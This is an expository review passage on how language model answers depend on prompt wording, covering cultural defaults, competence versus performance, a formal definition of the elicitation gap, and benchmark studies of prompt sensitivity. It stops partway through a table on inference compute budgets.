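# Prompt-Dependent Knowledge in Language Models and the Burden on Non-Western Users

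## Background: prompts, defaults and benchmarks

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their answers depend heavily on how the user words the request, and a model can get a fact wrong under one wording and right under another. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. When they asked GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, what colour a pumpkin is, in Japanese, it answered "orange". When they asked what colour a pumpkin is in Japan, it answered "green", which is the colour of most pumpkins there.

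The example comes from research on bilingual people. Japanese learners of English often call a pumpkin green, but correctly say "orange" when asked about pumpkins in America. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake, answering "orange" where "green" was correct.

One pair of answers proves little about GPT-4o in general, and adding "in Japan" arguably changes the question as well as its wording. But the example raises two issues. The first is whether the model in some sense knew that Japanese pumpkins are green when it answered "orange", and how much other knowledge it has that only a well-made prompt brings out. The second is the extra work for some users. An American who asks in English gets a fitting answer at once, while a Japanese user has to notice that the answer is off, work out why, and think of adding the country. Some critics argue that this work falls unfairly on non-Western users, meaning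 users outside Western Europe, North America and Australasia. This grouping is rough, since it includes places as different as Tokyo and Dhaka.

### What a model does with a prompt

A prompt is the text that a model receives before it starts to write. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Layer after layer of arithmetic then updates the numbers, mixing in information from the tokens that came before. From the final numbers for the last token, written *h*, the model computes a probability for every token *v* in its vocabulary:

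P(next token = *v*) = exp(*W*ᵥ · *h*) / Σᵤ exp(*W*ᵤ · *h*)

Here *W*ᵥ stands for the weights that the model learned for token *v*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Its choice depends on a setting called temperature. At zero it always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable tokens more often. The procedure calculates probabilities for one particular text, including the words "in Japan", and never looks up a stored opinion about pumpkins.

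The user usually writes only part of the prompt. Before the user's text, the company that runs a chatbot adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that take priority over the user's own. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content, so a user who requests a picture of Mario and Luigi rescuing Princess Peach is refused. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) points out that these instructions can also persist from one conversation to the next, whereas a user's request applies only to the task at hand.

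A system prompt can also include information such as the country where the user lives, so the user doesn't have to type it. Cultural prompting means naming a country, culture or identity in the prompt so that the answer fits it. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) gave eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, a questionnaire about values, first with no country named and then with cultural prompting for each of six countries.

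Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, calls these steps a chain of thought and illustrates them with a riddle about something that looks dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it drowns. A system that answers straight away gives "sugar cube", with a made-up reason why each line fits. A reasoning system lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checks them against the clues, and answers "coffee bean". The steps help because the model computes each new token from the text so far, including the steps already written, and because writing them adds computation before the answer.

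Users once had to ask for such steps, but developers now train models to produce them without being asked, so users need less prompting skill. A reasoning model could in principle also infer that someone who writes in Japanese probably means Japanese pumpkins. Veselovsky and colleagues tested no reasoning models, so their results don't show whether one would.

### Where default answers come from

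Developers build a model in two main stages. In pre-training, they train it to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they refine the base model with selected examples and rewards for good replies, often using human judgements of which replies are better.

The pre-training text is very uneven. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes as a non-profit's collection of over 300 billion web pages, with English usually making up nearly half of any month's additions. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) sets each language's share of the pages beside its share of the world's speakers:

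| Language | Common Crawl pages (%) | Speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 |

The languages in a given model's training data are harder to establish, since few developers publish the mix. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was trained on text that was 93% English, according to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025). *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated the mix for several later open-weight models, which anyone can download, by having each generate 100,000 sequences and identifying the languages in them. The output was heavily skewed towards English.

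A model trained mostly on English text has more data on some subjects than on others. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) gives two examples: Christmas probably appears in the training data much more often than Diwali, and New York much more often than Nairobi. When a prompt doesn't specify a country, the most probable continuation tends to be the one that fits most of that data. This is the usual explanation for default answers, and it is probably right but incomplete. In the table, Japanese has nearly four times as large a share of the pages as of the speakers, yet GPT-4o still said "orange".

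Post-training also affects the default. *Location Not Found* (2026) compared base models with versions further trained to follow requests (instruction tuning). The tuned versions defaulted to United States answers more often, although tuning tended to reduce bias between other regions. Among both base and tuned models, the larger ones had a stronger American default.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) found a similar effect in geopolitics. The spread in models' preferences between countries widened after post-training in six of seven model families. In Qwen, a Chinese family, it rose from 3.9 to 30.3 percentage points. This result concerns preferences rather than knowledge, so it is only loosely relevant to what models know about pumpkins, but it does show that a developer's choices in post-training can strengthen a slant that was weak in the base model.

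### Benchmarks, and what elicitation means

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the United States standards agency NIST, describes automatically scored benchmarks as a common measurement tool that is useful when time or expertise is limited but does not suit every purpose.

The benchmark of Veselovsky and colleagues includes a question about the most common alcoholic drink "around here", with rakı and whiskey as answer choices. The researchers put such questions to a model in several forms. One form is in English and begins with "I live in Turkey". Another is in Turkish and mentions no country, so the language is the only hint. They call the first form explicit and the second implicit. The difference in accuracy between them is the explicit–implicit localization gap, which usually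 exceeded ten percentage points in the seven models they tested, all from 2024.

So one model can get two quite different scores on what is nominally the same test. Even changes that carry no information, such as reordering the answer options, can affect a score. The team ran every item in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out this effect.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The guidance notes that a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. Yet it also recommends that tests resemble actual use as far as is practical, and real users write many prompts that suit the model badly.

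Elicitation means getting a trained model to do better than it does on a simple request. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the main techniques. An evaluator can word the prompt so that the model breaks the task into parts, give the model tools such as a web browser, or generate many answers and keep the best. More elaborate set-ups lead the model through rounds of revision or have several copies criticise one another. For security reasons, the institute wants to know what a skilled or malicious person could get out of a model, and its answers to plain questions may badly understate that.

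Elicitation can also overstate what a model knows, because someone who rewords a prompt until the score rises may only have found wording that suits those items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to adjust prompts on part of the benchmark, typically 70 to 80% of the items, and to report results only from items they set aside.

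*Default performance* is how well a model does on the prompts that ordinary users write, with no added technique or context. *Elicited performance* is how well the same model does after a stated amount of effort to bring out its best, through prompting, tools, more computation or further training. The *elicitation gap* is elicited performance minus default performance on the same task.

The words "a stated amount" matter because elicited performance has no natural upper limit. The effort in the pumpkin case was only a mention of Japan, but in a security test it may be weeks of engineering, and a figure is hard to interpret without knowing the effort behind it. Which of the two performances evaluators should publish is disputed.

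### The Western default and the trouble with measuring culture

Researchers use "Western default" and "Western bias" to mean, roughly, a model's systematic tendency to fall back on Western values, norms, practices and names when the prompt doesn't specify a culture, and sometimes even when it specifies a non-Western one. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) sets out this definition.

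The tendency appears in fairly recent models. *DiSCo* (2026) had six of them choose among options from 12 cultures with no information about the user. They chose British options 18.2% of the time and American options 17.0%, whereas an even spread would have given each culture 8.3%. Several of the six, including GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3 8B, are small, so the figures may not hold for the strongest systems. Nearly two-thirds of the choices went to the other ten cultures, so "default" here means a tendency rather than a fixed answer.

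The lean also varies by subject. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors models produced when no culture was named with those they produced for particular cultures. For time and death, the default metaphors were closer to the American ones than to those of some other cultures. For success, they were sometimes closer to those of a non-American culture, and for freedom, they were closer to the American ones in some comparisons and to another culture's in others.

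*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It placed models on a two-dimensional map of human values. Every model that received a position, including the Chinese models, landed in the self-expression half of the map, and a model tuned to represent Arabic-speaking culture received no position. The study concludes that the apparent Western bias has less to do with training data than with the test itself, which consists of ten survey questions in English. This is a serious problem for research that relies on this survey, but much less of one for results about facts, names and everyday choices, which come from other tests.

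Almost all of these studies measure culture through a proxy, nearly always country or language. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) surveyed 90 papers and counted 37 that used region, 35 that used language and 17 that used both. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 375 papers and found that cultural datasets rely more on coarse proxies than on established frameworks from social science. Language is convenient because every prompt has one, while facts about the user's surroundings are available only if someone supplies them.

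It is also imprecise. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) notes that a medical question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, each with different clinical norms, health beliefs and available resources.

Treating each country as a single culture also hides its ethnic, linguistic and religious differences, and some benchmarks use even broader categories. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises one benchmark that groups Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and another that equates Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture" and so overlooks Arabic speakers who live elsewhere.

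*Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) argues that such proxies capture only part of a culture but are still useful. That seems fair, provided one remembers what each test counts as a right answer. Veselovsky and colleagues, who call language a noisy proxy, include an item that asks whether the user most likely lives in Chicago or Istanbul. When the question is in Turkish, they accept only Istanbul, which is a sensible guess but wrong for a Turkish speaker in Chicago.

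## What it means for a model to know something it does not say

Whether GPT-4o knew all along that Japanese pumpkins are green depends on what counts as knowing. Its two answers may mean that it did, but a single right answer can also come from luck or from a hint in the question. Linguists and psychologists have faced a similar problem with people for decades, and much of the current thinking about models borrows from them.

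### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of it. The two differ because people get distracted, forget how a long sentence began and change their plans halfway through. A linguist has to work out which rules a speaker has mastered from speech that is full of false starts. Asking the speaker isn't a reliable alternative, because people can be wrong about what they know of their own language. Asking a model what it knows presumably has the same limitation.

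*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argued that researchers should distinguish between performance and competence in machines, as psychologists already do in infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But in a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect things to fall, and drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

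Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm that the underlying ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words but never the grammar. Firestone found a similar case in nine older image-recognition networks, which performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. No difference in the test conditions seemed to explain their failure.

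Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models in only one direction. Researchers readily suspect that a model that answers well lacks competence, but seldom that a model that answers badly has it. Millière and Rathkopf call this failure to consider competence behind a bad answer "auxiliary oversight". They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which makes no reference to human knowledge.

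They describe three kinds of obstacle that can make a competent model fail:

- **Extra demands in the task.** One study found that people beat models at sentences with clauses nested inside one another. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received nothing. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.
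- **Too little computation.** A small experimental model had to say what was too big in a sentence about putting glow sticks into jars. It preferred "jars" after a few rounds of internal computation and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more.
- **Interference.** Small networks that have learned a general method for a type of arithmetic can still get new sums wrong, because answers memorised earlier in training get in the way.

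Interference is a plausible explanation for the orange pumpkin, since the common association between pumpkins and orange could override a rarer one. Testing this would require examining the model's internal states. Millière and Rathkopf recommend doing so wherever possible, because they think later findings can overturn conclusions drawn from either successes or failures.

### What it would take to have the capability

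"Ideal conditions" is vague. Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a more exact account in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, they hold that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions, such as a prompt wording and a temperature setting, under which the model's output across many questions is correct if it is best explained as directed at the task.

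Harding and Sharadin suggest changing the input to test whether a model is "trying" to do a task, in a sense that implies nothing about a mind. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. An output that passes both checks counts as an attempt at addition, whether or not the sum is right.

The word "reliably" excludes success by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could in principle produce any answer a real model produces, but hardly anyone would say it can do arithmetic. A single failure also proves little. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because ambiguous wording or a mistake in reading the model's answer may have caused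 the failure.

On this account, the pumpkin answers alone do not show that GPT-4o can give facts about Japan. A tester would need to ask about many such facts, each in several wordings. The answer should change from "green" to "orange" when "Japan" is replaced with "America", but stay the same when the question is only reworded. If "orange" was a reasonable answer to a question about pumpkins in general, it is not evidence that the model lacks knowledge of Japan, although it is just as unhelpful to the person asking.

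We should judge memorisation differently for facts than for skills. Millière and Rathkopf say that a model with a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle a new sum. But nobody can work out the colour of Japanese pumpkins from first principles, so knowing it consists of remembering it. A factual test can still mislead if the model has memorised the test question together with its answer, because the model may then fail when someone asks for the same fact differently.

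### Defining the gap

The definitions of default performance, elicited performance and the elicitation gap can now be written as formulas. Let *m* be a model and *t* a task, meaning a set of questions with a rule for scoring answers. Let *u* be a group of users, and *P*ᵤ the distribution of the prompts they write when they ask those questions. Let *s*(*m*, *x*) be the model's average score on prompt *x*. Then:

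Default: D(*m*, *t*, *u*) = the average of *s*(*m*, *x*) over prompts *x* drawn from *P*ᵤ

Elicited: E(*m*, *t*, *B*) = the best average score on *t* that any method costing at most *B* achieves

Gap: G(*m*, *t*, *u*, *B*) = E(*m*, *t*, *B*) − D(*m*, *t*, *u*)

The budget *B* can be measured in words added to the prompt, tokens of reasoning, hours of an engineer's time, or money. Nobody can try every method, so evaluators report the best one they found. A larger budget can raise *E* but cannot lower it, because it allows everything the smaller one did.

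The gap therefore belongs to a model, a task, a group and a budget together. Suppose a model faces 100 questions about everyday life in Japan. Residents of Japan seldom think to name the country, while foreign visitors nearly always do. These numbers are invented:

| Prompt | Score (%) | Residents' prompts (%) | Visitors' prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names no country | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| Names Japan | 80 | 20 | 90 |

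The model's default score is 56% for residents (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80) and 77% for visitors (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 80). If only one added phrase is allowed, the best method is to name Japan every time, which scores 80%. The gap is then 24 points for residents and 3 for visitors. If a long chain of thought is also allowed and raises the best score to 86%, the gaps grow to 30 and 9 points.

The difference between the two groups is 21 points under both budgets, because both groups ask the same questions and E cancels out. E doesn't cancel when each group asks about its own country. Suppose Americans who ask about American life get 93% by default, and one added phrase raises this to 95%. Their default score is then 37 points higher than the Japanese residents' score, with 15 points coming from the difference in elicited performance (95 − 80) and 22 from the difference in gaps (24 − 2). Giving everyone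 the best prompt within the budget would remove the 22 points and leave the 15.

A model's score can depend heavily on its reasoning budget even when the prompt stays the same. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of models that check clinical notes for omissions, ran one prompt with and without reasoning. The score was 0.546 without reasoning and 0.669 with high reasoning effort and a limit of 12,000 tokens.

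More computation doesn't necessarily remove a performance gap between languages. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) ran Claude 4.7 Opus at two high levels of reasoning effort and compared its results in Italian, Japanese and Turkish with those in English. The size of the remaining gap depended on which capability the test measured.

Further training is the hardest kind of effort to interpret, because it can teach a model something new as well as bring out what it already knew. Harding and Sharadin treat the retrained model as a different model, but add that if very little training is enough, this is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. An evaluator who retrains a model should therefore report that result separately from the result of prompting alone.

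### Whose knowledge is it?

The formula for elicited performance allows any method within the budget, including one in which the prompter does the real work. Harding and Sharadin's checks help to exclude such methods, and three criteria follow fairly directly:

1. Someone who doesn't know the answer could have written the prompt and chosen the final output.
2. The answer changes when the question changes in substance, and stays the same when only the wording changes.
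3. The score is higher than a guesser would get with the same help.

A prompt that contains the answer fails the first two. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, but it would do the same for 24 + 34. Likewise, telling a model that Japanese pumpkins are green and then asking their colour tests only whether it can repeat a sentence.

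Real experiments can come close to this unintentionally. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None resolved its problem through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or anything similar. When Shigemura asked directly for examples of such solutions, the three models produced them in 80 to 87% of trials. Shigemura takes this as proof that the models had the content but did not express it. But one of the requests itself mentioned supernatural intervention and unexplained coincidence, so a model could answer partly by repeating it. These models certainly know what a miracle is, but their answers to that request are weak evidence of it. The study also relied on one person to classify the outputs.

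**A cue that rules out wrong options** is less clear-cut. In the rakı question from the previous section, the words "I live in Turkey" don't mention a drink. Someone who had never heard of rakı could write them, and the model has to connect Turkey with rakı. The user has told the model something about themselves that it couldn't otherwise know, so the knowledge about drinks seems to belong to the model.

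But the model may know only that "rakı" looks Turkish and "whiskey" doesn't. In a hypothetical version with four drinks, two of them with Turkish names, a model that recognises Turkish names but knows nothing about drinking habits could use the cue to eliminate two options and guess between the others. Its chance of answering correctly would rise from 25% to 50%.

A simple correction shows how much of an improvement this explains. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the *k* options that remain. If its score is *S*, the share of answers it knows is:

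(*S* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Correcting for guessing, a score of 40% with four options gives an estimated knowledge rate of (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 20%. If the cue leaves two options and the score rises to 60%, the estimate is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50, also 20%. The score went up by 20 points, but the model showed no additional knowledge of drinks. Real models don't guess evenly, so the correction is rough. A better test would offer only drinks with Turkish names, so that recognising the language doesn't help.

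An expert who picks the best of a model's twenty answers supplies at least the final judgement. A program that guesses at random among four options has a 99.7% chance of being right at least once in twenty attempts (1 − 0.75²⁰), and the expert can then pick out the right answer and report a nearly perfect score. Even a model that is right only one time in ten has an 88% chance of producing at least one right answer in twenty, but this doesn't help a user who can't tell which answer is right.

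*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the model's probability of success on each question. It sets one threshold below which success is practically impossible and a higher one above which the model is reliable, so that a lucky guess doesn't count as a stable ability.

It also matters who chooses among the twenty answers. If software picks the most common one, nobody has to know the right answer, and the model and the software share credit for the result. The same is true when a program can check the answers, as when computer code has to pass a set of tests. Guessing is also a much less likely explanation for correct code, because random text almost never forms a working program. Facts about daily life usually can't be checked this way, and the person choosing has to know the answer already.

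A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, put there by someone who already knew it, so the model only has to recognise it. That is real knowledge if the model scores well above chance and still does when the options are reordered, but a user with an open question needs more than recognition.

A fixed list of answers can also make a system look worse than it is. Firestone describes image-recognition networks that labelled patterns of visual noise as "crossword puzzle". The networks had to choose from a fixed set of labels and couldn't answer that the picture showed nothing in particular. When researchers gave people the same restricted choice, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

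### How the answer format can create or remove a deficit

Testing a model on recognition can give different results from testing it on production. In an early systematic comparison, *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested 13 openly available base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

In one comparison, the models either wrote an answer or chose from given ones. The problems were number puzzles and trick questions, such as finding the price of a coat when a chair and the coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50. To determine a model's choice, Hu and Frank checked which answer it gave a higher probability.

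The other comparison was between asking a model a question about language, such as which of two sentences was more grammatical, and reading the relevant probabilities directly. With the direct method, the model only has to assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability. It doesn't have to understand a question about grammar.

The less demanding format generally gave better results, and the difference was larger in smaller models. This interaction with size was statistically significant in three of the four subjects, all but the trick questions. The Pythia family of models didn't clearly follow the pattern. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points in its training and found that the less demanding format revealed abilities earlier.

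These models were small by current standards and had no further training to follow instructions, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about the systems people use in late 2026. Choosing an answer is also not always easier for models than producing one. Hu and Frank mention another study in which models did better at producing answers, perhaps because the wrong options were deliberately difficult.

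In a more recent case, changing the answer format reversed a conclusion about whether models had lost knowledge. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a study from August, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) further trained models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. On 300 commonsense questions, all twelve retrained versions they examined scored 3.0 points below the originals, which suggested that learning to reason in Greek had made the models forget something. When the researchers repeated the questions and asked only for the letter of the answer, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points, and they withdrew the claim.

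The researchers conclude that the models had never lost the capability, which goes somewhat further than their evidence. On their full set of commonsense questions, with reasoning, the retrained Alibaba model scored 75.8% and the original 82.4%. When they counted only answers in the requested form, the difference shrank but remained, at 78.8% against 82.8%. Changing only the random seed used in retraining could also move a model's overall score by 7.7 points, so a gain of 1.7 points is too small to rely on. The reversal does establish that the original 3.0-point difference could not be read as a loss of knowledge.

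Asking for only a letter removed an apparent deficit in one subject but created one on logic problems, where the original model scored 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Those problems need intermediate steps, which the format did not allow.

The scoring software also introduced errors. An early version took the last option mentioned in a response as the model's answer, so a model that gave the right letter and then explained why the others were wrong lost the mark. On one set of questions, this produced a false difference of 29.8 points. The software also misread Greek numbers, a fault that a test in English would never have exposed. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands, but the software read 17.500 as seventeen and a half instead of seventeen thousand five hundred. Only 5 of 1,100 answers lost marks this way, but all five were correct.

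### Does an ability count if few prompts bring it out?

The discussion so far has judged the model under favourable conditions. The opposing view is that a product lacks a capability if it appears only under rare prompts, because people don't benefit from knowledge that their own prompts never bring out. HELM, an evaluation framework from 2022, takes a similar position. It treats prompts as part of users' behaviour and tests different models with the same wording.

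Harding and Sharadin reply that this confuses what a model can do with what its users can do with it. They distinguish a generic ability from one that is specific to a deployment. Suppose a company adds a perfect filter that blocks all hate speech a model writes. The model can still write hate speech even though the product can't deliver it. Similarly, GPT-4o may be able to give local facts about Japan even though a chatbot built on it can't do so for people who never name the country. Elicited performance describes the model's ability, not the product's default performance for a particular group.

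This answers the charge of confusion, but the critic still has a point that "some set of conditions" is generous. Harding and Sharadin discuss a model trained so successfully that no prompt gets it to attempt hate speech. On their account, the model might still count as able to produce hate speech, since it would succeed if it tried, yet it seems more natural to say that the training removed the ability. As a possible repair, they suggest also asking how likely the model is to take the necessary action. Something similar seems right for prompts. A model's knowledge of Japanese pumpkins counts for a good deal if two ordinary words get "green" out of it, but for very little if only a bizarre string of characters does. Stating the budget shows this difference.

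Knowledge that users rarely see also matters for practical reasons. A developer can improve the answers without retraining the model by adding the user's country to the system prompt, but only if the model has the relevant facts. Whether a prompt is rare also depends on who is asking. In the invented example, the same model would seem well informed about Japan to tourists, who usually name the country, and poorly informed to residents.

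## The gap between default and elicited performance in general capability tests

Most measurements of the elicitation gap come from tests of mathematics, science, medicine and programming, not culture. Questions in these tests usually contain all the information a model needs and have agreed answers, so a higher score under a better prompt is fairly easy to interpret.

### Early findings

In 2022, researchers found that models solved many more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps. The first experiments put worked examples in the prompt. Khan (2025) recounts in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* that Kojima and colleagues then got a similar improvement without examples by adding the phrase "Let's think step-by-step".

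Changes that should have made no difference also affected scores. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues drew attention to the effect of trivial formatting changes. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that labelling answer options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four models on a set of school science questions.

By March 2024, evaluators were also measuring the gap in agents. An agent is a model inside a program, called a scaffold or harness, that lets it take one action after another, such as running commands on a computer. On 195 moderately easy tasks, an agent using GPT-4 with only pre-training succeeded 5% of the time. OpenAI's post-training raised this to 30%. The evaluators then improved the prompts and tools and had a second model pick the best of eight proposed actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the 8-point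 gain was not statistically significant.

These results come from models that are long out of date, and current models do much of this without being asked. More recent studies measure how much a better prompt or setup can still improve performance.

### Better prompts on standard benchmarks

The HELM evaluation framework tests every model with the same wording, normally a plain prompt that doesn't ask for reasoning. For *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), Aali, Mohsin and colleagues re-ran seven HELM benchmarks on six models. Four of the benchmarks cover medicine, and the others cover school mathematics, graduate-level science and mixed reasoning.

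The researchers compared the plain prompt with four alternatives. One used nearly the same instructions in a different software format, and another added a request for step-by-step reasoning. For the other two, software searched for the worked examples that gave the best results on practice questions, and for one of these it also rewrote the instructions. The search never used the test questions.

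| Model | Plain prompt (%) | Step-by-step (%) | Best prompt (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 4.9 |
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 59.0 | 60.4 | 12.6 |

The best prompt added about 6 percentage points on average. This slightly overstates the gain, because the figure uses each model's best method as judged on the test itself. But asking the models to work step by step was enough to raise the average from 60.5% to 66.2%, so this one instruction produced nearly all of the gain, and the automated search added almost nothing.

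The order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Some of these changes are too small to mean much. On the mixed reasoning test, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.8 points with the plain prompt and trailed it by 2.2 with the best one, and both differences are within the margin of error. The change on a test of medical calculations is larger. Claude scored 21.0% with the plain prompt, 13 points behind o3 Mini, and 35.3% with the best prompt, level with o3 Mini, whose score barely changed. Anyone choosing a model for such calculations from the original scores would have seen a large difference that one added instruction removes.

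o3 Mini, the only reasoning model of the six, gained the least. It wrote out steps without being asked, and its best average came from a prompt that didn't request them. Scores from HELM's plain prompt therefore probably understate how well current models perform by default, since many of them also reason without being asked.

A better prompt also helped little on a test in which models look for errors in clinical notes. Aali and colleagues suggest that the models lacked the necessary knowledge, in which case no prompt could have brought it out.

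### How much is a scoring error?

In the previous section, scoring software created a false difference by misreading Greek answers. Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording arises the same way. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4.1 mini and Google's Gemma 2, on six benchmarks, using twelve wordings of each benchmark's instructions. They scored the answers first with the usual automatic rules, and then with another model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

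On the school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the usual scoring rules ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a model as the judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between rankings under different wordings rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 would mean that the order never changed.

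A model's average score can stay stable across prompt wordings even when its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark. All twelve wordings led to the same verdict, right or wrong, on only 73% of the questions, and on 52% of the graduate-level science questions, which were the hardest. On the rest, a model gave a right answer under some wordings and a wrong one under others.

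These differences nearly cancel out over a whole benchmark, so the average hardly moves and remains useful for comparing models. But the differences still matter to someone who asks one question once.

The twelve wordings also left the task unchanged. The study therefore shows that rewording has a small effect on averages, but it doesn't contradict the gains that Aali and colleagues got by adding a request for reasoning.

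### When elaborate prompts stop helping

Khan tested whether stricter instructions improve on a simple request for steps. The strict prompt described the model as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and forbade it to use common sense or outside knowledge. Khan ran three OpenAI models on 100 school mathematics problems, then GPT-5 on the full set of 1,317.

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini (%) | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-5 (%) | GPT-5, full set (%) |
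|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 86 | 88 | 97 | 94.00 |
| Step-by-step | 91 | 93 | 99 | 96.36 |
| Strict rules | 93 | 97 | 97 | 94.00 |

The strict rules were the best prompt for GPT-4o but not for GPT-5, which Khan calls a "prompting inversion." In one problem, the price of lemonade stays "the same" on the second day. Under the strict rules, GPT-5 treated this as ambiguous between the price per cup and the day's total, and gave no answer. With the simple request, it answered correctly.

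The evidence is weaker than the name suggests. The advantage of strict rules on GPT-4o was four problems out of 100, and Khan ran each problem only once. The full run on GPT-5 is more convincing, but there the strict rules did exactly as well as the bare question, so they cancelled the benefit of asking for steps without lowering performance any further.

Asking for shorter answers can also improve a model's performance. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 open-weight models on 1,485 problems and found 115 on which small models beat large ones. When Hakim asked four of the larger models to keep their answers short on those problems, their accuracy rose by 26 points, while that of three small models fell by 3. Apparently, writing at length had led the large models to wrong answers on problems they could solve. But Hakim chose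 the 115 problems because large models did badly on them, which left unusual room for improvement, so the 26-point gain is weak evidence of what would happen on an ordinary set of questions.

Neither study shows that more effort lowers elicited performance, since an evaluator can always go back to the simpler prompt. In practice, however, advice about prompting goes out of date. A user who learned strict rules on GPT-4o would have done better to drop them for GPT-5.

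### Longer tasks and larger budgets

For difficult tasks, the amount of computation can matter more than the wording of the prompt. Most published tests stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, turns or hours, and count an unfinished task as a failure. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when models can continue. It tested three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks.

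Each run could use between 5 million and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When a run grew too long for the model to process at once, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs the software reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it confirmed only that the answer was saved.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
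|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
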